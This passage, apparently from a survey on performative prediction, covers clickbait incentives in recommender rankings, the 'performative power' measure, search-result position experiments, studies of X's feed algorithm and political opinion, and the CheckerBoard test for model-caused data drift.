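| Ranking | Quality | Clickbait | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.515 | 1.512 | 0.003 |
| By quality | 0.667 | 0 | 1.667 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to put effort into their content, and the user still gets the baseline benefit of 1. Ranking by engagement leads to better content, but clickbait cancels almost all of the benefit to the user. Ranking by quality would be best, but platforms often can't observe quality directly. The paper also shows that when users differ in their tolerance for clickbait, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators respond to the ranking.

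Making clickbait more expensive can lower quality. If it cost half as much as quality instead of a tenth, the average quality of the recommended item would fall from 0.515 to 0.139, because creators would still need clickbait to compete and would have less left to spend on quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest a platform could improve quality by being more open about its metric, which would make it easier to game. But higher average quality doesn't necessarily make users better off. In this example, their benefit is slightly higher when clickbait is expensive (0.083), because some items contain less of it.

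The model assumes that users can judge an item before consuming it. Clickbait often works because they can't, so in practice creators may be able to use more of it than the model predicts.

Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between clickbait and quality using a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their personalised and chronological feeds. They measured clickbait by how angry a tweet's author seemed and quality by the tweet's number of favourites. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. It was positive for both political and non-political tweets, but for non-political tweets in the chronological feed it was close to zero and not statistically significant.

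These correlations are weak, and favourites are a poor measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. If anger attracts favourites, angry tweets will get more of them even when they are no better than other tweets. The survey data come from a real platform and agree with the prediction, but they also fit this simpler explanation.

### Whether creators reach an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if creators end up near it, and in the contest for one user they may not. Suppose two creators take turns choosing their best response. Each makes an item slightly better than the other's, until quality approaches 1 and winning is no longer worth the effort. One creator then makes nothing, the other cuts quality to almost zero, and the race starts again. If quality rises in equal small steps, the best item has an average quality of 0.5, compared with 0.8 in the mixed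 equilibrium.

Learning is easier in some other games. *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets* (Zhu, Cheung and Xie, 2025) cites earlier papers on creator games that are potential games. In these games, a single function rises whenever a creator improves their own payoff, and creators who keep improving their choices reach an equilibrium. In the audits by Hron and colleagues, where exposure changed smoothly with content, simulated creators who made small improvements also settled down in every run. But the method finds only points where no small change helps, so a creator might still gain by switching to a very different genre.

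Zhu, Cheung and Xie add users who are drawn to popular items. In their model, the chance that a user tries an item is proportional to its visibility times its popularity to the power r. Users who try an item accept it with a probability equal to its quality. Once popularity settles, creators choose the quality that would earn them the most at their current popularity, and the process repeats.

Suppose two equally visible creators have costs of q², and one starts with 60 per cent of the popularity. The more popular creator has more to gain from quality, so invests more in it. Each round then raises the ratio between their shares to the power r/(1 − r). If r is 0.25, the leader's share falls to 53 per cent and then 51 per cent, approaching an even split. If r is 0.6, it rises to 65, 71, 80 and 89 per cent, and the leader eventually has nearly the whole audience. The other creator would have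 won that audience if they had started ahead.

The paper proves that the combined responses of users and creators are equivalent to mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, on a function that can have several low points. In earlier work, which held quality fixed, the function had a single low point, so the market always reached the same outcome. When creators adjust their quality, the outcome can depend on which creators were popular at the start. A platform may be able to change this by adjusting how much its ranking favours items that are already popular.

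The model of users draws on a large experiment on music downloads by Salganik and others (2006), which studied how social influence affects what becomes popular. The model of creators has no comparable empirical basis. To test it, researchers would need to track what creators make before and after a platform changes its ranking or payments, and compare it with the work of similar creators the change didn't affect.

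## Measuring how much a deployed system changes behaviour

Most of the results so far depend on how strongly people react to a deployed system, and most of the examples simply assumed a strength. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure it. Performative power is the largest average change in participants' data that a firm could cause by an action open to it:

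P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) · Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of participants, such as a video site's viewers, and |U| is their number. Participant u's current data are z(u), and they would be z_f(u) if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over random outcomes. F is the set of actions considered, and sup is the largest of the resulting averages, or the value they approach if there is no largest.

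Suppose a site has four viewers, records how many minutes of political video each one watches per day, and can either promote such videos or hide them.

| Viewer | Now | If promoted | If hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| D | 40 | 36 | 33 |
| Average change per viewer | | 3 | 6 |

The site's performative power is 6 minutes. Promoting politics counts as a change of 3 minutes, because increases and decreases in viewing don't cancel. It would raise average viewing by only 1 minute, because viewer D would watch less. Unlike sensitivity, performative power also includes changes that leave the overall distribution the same, such as two people swapping how much they watch.

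The result depends on which actions, participants and data the investigator chooses. If F included shutting down the site, P would be at least 25 minutes. The participants could also be creators, with features of their videos as the data. Hardt and colleagues leave these choices to whoever studies a particular market. They also stress that power is not the same as harm, and a change of 6 minutes counts the same whether or not viewers are glad of it.

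A firm with little performative power has little to gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues proved that the model that best fits current data has a performative risk at most 4·L_z·P above the minimum, where L_z again limits how much the loss changes per unit of change in a data point. This bound can be very loose. In the biased coin example, with the stable model in use, the most disruptive change would be to move θ from 0.25 to −0.5, which would alter 15 per cent of outcomes. The bound is then 0.6, but the stable model's performative risk is only about 0.004 above the minimum. The bound is therefore informative mainly when P is close to zero.

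### Monopolists, personalisation and rivals

Hardt and colleagues used strategic classification to check that the measure behaves as an economist would expect. In the earlier lending example, applicants value acceptance at 1 and pay 5 per unit to raise their scores. With a single threshold, only applicants who start less than 0.2 below it respond. They make up a fifth of all applicants and raise their scores by 0.1 on average, so the lender's power, measured from the original scores, is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

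Personalisation raises this to 0.2, if scores can go above 1. The lender could set each applicant's threshold exactly 0.2 above their original score, and every applicant would then raise their score by 0.2, at a cost equal to what acceptance is worth to them. Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm that can tailor its rule to each person this way reaches the maximum power that people's costs allow.

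Outside options reduce power because people won't spend more on a service than it is worth to them over the alternative. If applicants could get a benefit of 0.4 elsewhere, they would spend at most 0.6 and raise their scores by at most 0.12. The lender's power would then fall to 0.12 with personal thresholds and to about 0.007 with a single threshold. A monopolist whose users have no outside options therefore has the most power.

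If two lenders offer identical services and applicants always choose the better deal, each lender's power falls to zero. Each can win the other's applicants by setting a slightly lower threshold, so both keep lowering theirs until any further cut would lose money. A lender that then raised its threshold would only send its applicants to its rival, where they would need the same scores as before. This resembles Bertrand competition in economics, where two sellers of identical goods are enough to push the price down to cost.

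Zero power here means that neither lender can change people's behaviour by acting alone. Applicants still raise their scores to meet the common threshold, and the lenders could change that threshold together. Similarly, the ten forecasters who shared influence over the biased coin would exaggerate more if they acted together. The result for two lenders also requires that people lose nothing by switching, which is rarely true on a platform where they have built up contacts or a viewing history.

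### What one action can show

An investigator can't test every action a firm might take, but the effect of any one action is a lower bound on P, because P is the largest effect of any available action. Someone who tested only the promotion of political videos on the four viewers would conclude that the site's power is at least 3 minutes, though it is actually 6.

For platforms that rank content, a convenient action is to swap the first two items. The causal effect of position is the resulting change in the probability that a user picks the item that was originally first. Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power is at least this large if the firm can adjust its scores enough to swap the top two items for every user, and if what one user sees doesn't affect what another user picks (no interference). Without the second condition, the effect of a swap for one user might not carry over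 to a swap for everybody.

This lets researchers reuse measurements that others made for different purposes. Hardt and colleagues took one from a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who compared ads whose ranking scores put them just above or just below the boundary between the first and second slots. Ads in the second slot received 0.02326 clicks per impression, and being in the first slot added 0.0048, an increase of 21 per cent.

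Hardt and colleagues call this a substantial ability to shape which ads people click on. It matters a good deal to advertisers, whose traffic depends on those clicks. But the lower bound on P is only 0.0048, because the swap changes what happens in fewer than one search in 200.

### Rearranging search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured position effects in ordinary web searches without help from the search engines. Its 85 participants installed a browser extension called Powermeter and searched as usual between September 2023 and January 2024. For each query, the extension randomly left the results page alone or made one of six changes before the user saw it. Three changes swapped results, two hid shopping boxes or ads, and one did both.

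The extension recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each participant's first four days, when knowing they were in a study might have changed their behaviour, and clicks on pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, almost 99 per cent of them on Google.

Moving Google's top result down one place reduced the share of searches in which people clicked on it from 43 to 24 per cent. The table gives the loss as a share of the clicks the result would otherwise have received. The last four rows cover only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box. The extension could hide elements but not add them, so those rows compare pages with the boxes or ads to pages where the extension had hidden them.

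| Change | Result affected | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| First and second results swapped | First | 44% |
| First and third results swapped | First | more than half |
| Second and third results swapped | Second | 39% |
| Shopping box added | First | 23% |
| Shopping box and ads added | First | 44% |
| Box added and results swapped | First | 53% |
| Box and ads added and results swapped | First | 66% |

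Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that ranked results by raw clicks, in the same order for everyone, would therefore have kept any of these orders, as with the two films in the earlier example. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that all these rankings are performatively stable in this sense. They also found signs that Google's own order reflected relevance, since its usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there.

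The effect of moving a single result is well established for these participants, because each saw many randomly chosen arrangements. How far it applies to other people is less certain, since the researchers recruited participants through personal contact and email. But the European Commission had reported a loss of similar size in the United Kingdom when a result moved down two places. The 66 per cent figure is less secure than the others because searches with a shopping box made up only 3.2 per cent of the data, or fewer than 2,000 clicks spread over several arrangements.

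Small rearrangements also don't change how much people trust the search engine. Users probably click on the first result partly because it is usually good. If Google kept putting worse results first, they might start to look further down or use another search engine. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, an experiment on Bing for the European Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

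That investigation concerned Google's own comparison-shopping service, which Google displayed prominently while its ranking algorithm pushed rival services down the page. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the experiment to estimate how much of a rival's traffic Google could influence. Suppose 80 per cent of the rival's visitors come from Google, and that 70 per cent of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. Suppose also that the loss is 66 per cent in first place and a fifth smaller in second. Applying the smaller loss to both places gives

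0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 30%.

The calculation shows that a firm with a large market share has much power over a rival's traffic only if it can redirect its users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the result a conservative lower bound, but it is conservative only if the assumed shares are right for that rival.

### Turning a feed algorithm on and off

A user can click on a different search result without changing their opinions. Evidence that recommendations change opinions is harder to obtain, and the early results were negative. Costa reports in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right* that researchers working with Meta during the 2020 US election switched off Facebook's algorithm and detected no change in people's political views.

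Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on the social network X to measure separately the effects of switching its algorithmic feed on and off. Nature Asia reports that 4,965 active users in the United States took part in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned them to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. They could measure both effects because some participants had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one.

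Switching on X's feed algorithm made people use X more and moved some of their opinions to the right. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) adds that opinions on the war in Ukraine shifted too. The researchers found no effect on which party people identified with.

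Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly by the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional media. It also led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, five of which belong to activists, and the algorithm leads them to follow 15 more activists. If they return to a chronological feed, activists will make up 17 per cent of the accounts in it, up from 5 per cent.

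This resembles models of populations with memory, in which the effect of a system depends on what people have already experienced. It may also explain the negative result from 2020. Facebook's users had lived with its algorithm for years, so removing it for a while may have left most of its influence in place. But Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also ranked different content by different rules, and nobody has run the reverse experiment on those Facebook users.

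The comparison within the X study also has a weakness, because people were randomly assigned a feed for the experiment but not the feed they had used before it. People who had been using the chronological feed may have differed from the rest, for instance by being easier to influence or by knowing less about the content the algorithm promotes. The effect of each switch is valid for the people who experienced it, but the difference between the two effects could partly reflect a difference between the groups.

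*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that reranked one kind of content instead of the whole feed. It lasted ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign and involved 1,256 users of X. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the researchers moved these posts up or down in participants' feeds in real time, without removing any.

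According to Northeastern Global News, participants who saw less of this content rated the opposing party about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 2 points cooler. The change is small, but the experiment lasted only ten days and participants couldn't notice the reranking. The experiment isolates the cause more precisely than switching a whole algorithm on or off, since it changed only the position of one type of post. The researchers did the reranking without the platform's cooperation, so others can repeat the experiment on platforms whose owners won't cooperate.

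Both studies measured opinions rather than tastes. The best evidence on tastes is still the field test with comics, in which the order of the categories affected how much people enjoyed them. Clicks alone can't show whether tastes have changed, because people also change their clicks to influence an algorithm, as they did in the music-player experiment. To show that a feed changes what people like, a trial would have to measure their enjoyment of the same content outside the feed, before exposure and long after.

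### What a trial on some users leaves out

A regulator or a platform usually wants to know the effect of changing the system permanently for everybody. A randomised trial measures the effect of treating some people for a limited time, which can be very different.

The simplest reason is that the effect may still be changing when the trial ends. Suppose that each week an opinion moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its final value. If the fraction is 10 per cent, a seven-week trial captures 52 per cent of the final effect, and a measured change of 5 points will grow to about 10. If the fraction is 1 per cent, the trial captures only 7 per cent, and the same 5 points will grow to more than 70. The change could also fade as people get used to the new feed. A single survey at the end of the trial can't distinguish between these cases, but repeated surveys during and after it can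 help. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

Interference between users can also make a small trial misleading. If a navigation service recommends a side road to 1 per cent of drivers after a concert, those drivers may get home ten minutes sooner. If it recommends the road to everyone, the road jams and nobody gains. For search results, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider it reasonable to assume no interference over short periods, because people generally don't see each other's clicks. The assumption is much less plausible on a social network, where people read and share each other's posts.

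Interference can also make a trial's estimate too low. Suppose that seeing fewer hostile posts makes someone 2 points warmer towards the other party, and that they would become another 3 points warmer if all their contacts received the same treatment, because calmer people write calmer posts. In a trial that treats a random half of users, half of each person's contacts are treated. Treated users become 3.5 points warmer and untreated users 1.5 points warmer, so the trial's estimate is 2 points, whereas treating everyone would make them 5 points warmer. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole groups of connected users to the same treatment, although that leaves them with fewer independent units to compare.

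Small trials also rarely cause creators to change what they post. When 1,256 people see hostile posts lower in their feeds, the creators lose almost none of their audience and have no reason to write differently. If X applied the same ranking to everyone, some creators might become more civil, and others might phrase their hostility so that the language model missed it. The ranking could therefore have a larger or smaller effect across the whole platform than it did in the trial.

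A trial can also hide instability in retraining. In the earlier example of a service that forecasts travel times, rain would add 12 minutes to the trip, and each minute of forecast delay reduces the actual delay by 1.5 minutes. If the service shows its forecasts to everyone, retraining makes them swing increasingly widely. If it shows them to only a tenth of drivers, each minute of forecast delay reduces the actual delay by only 0.15 minutes. Successive forecasts are then 12, 10.2, 10.47 and 10.43, so the model appears to settle quickly. If the service expanded the trial in stages and retrained at each one, the swings would take longer to die out as the share of drivers approached two thirds, and at two thirds they would no longer die out.

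### Detecting drift that a model causes

A company may also want to know whether its model is changing the data. Many tools can detect concept drift, which is any change over time in the process that generates the data, but they don't identify its cause. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a hospital's patients become older on average for reasons unrelated to its predictive model, whereas a triage system that changes patients' arrival times causes performative drift, meaning drift caused by the system itself.

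*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes CheckerBoard, an experimental test for performative drift. It temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern. For example, a lender might approve everyone with an income below some value and reject everyone above it for 1,000 applications, then do the opposite for the next 1,000, and so on. If approval attracts more applicants of the same kind, each group will grow while the lender approves it and stop growing when the pattern reverses. A recession might also change who applies, but its effect is unlikely to reverse every 1,000 applications.

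The method compares the first and last 100 cases in each period. It calculates how the density of cases changed where the artificial prediction was correct and where it was incorrect, then uses a standard statistical test to check whether the two sets of changes differ.

In simulations with 100,000 cases per run, CheckerBoard usually detected strong feedback and often missed weak feedback. In one set of runs with self-negating feedback, it raised an alarm in every run at the second-highest strength and in half the runs at a tenth of that strength. At the lowest strength it raised an alarm in 4 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent when there was no feedback.

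Across all experiments, between 0 and 20 per cent of runs without performative drift produced a false alarm. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard this as low, but the upper end is well above the 1 per cent significance level they set for the test. If one in ten of a company's data streams had performative drift, and the method caught every such case but had a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, it would flag ten of every 100 streams correctly and nine incorrectly.

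The researchers also tried two ordinary drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM. ADWIN, which monitors the data for changes, outperformed CheckerBoard when the deployed model was the only cause of drift, but it can't tell performative drift from any other kind. DDM, which looks for rising error, never detected the feedback. A self-fulfilling loop can lower a model's error, so a company that monitors only accuracy may see the loop as an improvement.

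CheckerBoard worked well despite sudden outside changes, unless they happened more often than the pattern reversed. Gradual change can still produce false results, for instance when a cluster of cases drifts from one side of the pattern to the other within a single period. The method also works less well alongside a real model. Detection was noticeably worse even when a simple threshold model handled only a quarter of the cases, because that model had pushed the data towards a stable state. Once the data stop changing, the method has no drift to detect, even if the model is keeping the data stable. A company should therefore run such a test before its model has settled, or deliberately disturb the model afterwards.

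So far, all the evidence comes from simulated feedback. Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real dataset with known performative drift, so they tested the method on three existing datasets with artificial feedback added. It detected all but the weakest feedback almost perfectly in data on drinking water and loans. It failed on credit-card data, where only 0.172 per cent of cases were fraudulent.

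The greatest practical obstacle is that the lender in the example would have to approve and reject people by an arbitrary pattern, deliberately getting many decisions wrong. That may be acceptable for ranking videos, but it would be hard to defend in lending or medicine. Small random changes to predictions do less damage and still reveal the size of the effect, as the coin-toss example showed. Where even small changes are unacceptable, an investigator has to rely on past data and make the assumptions this requires. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe developing better tests as an open problem and mention one approach from 2024, which uses control theory to estimate the effect from users' repeated interactions with a platform.
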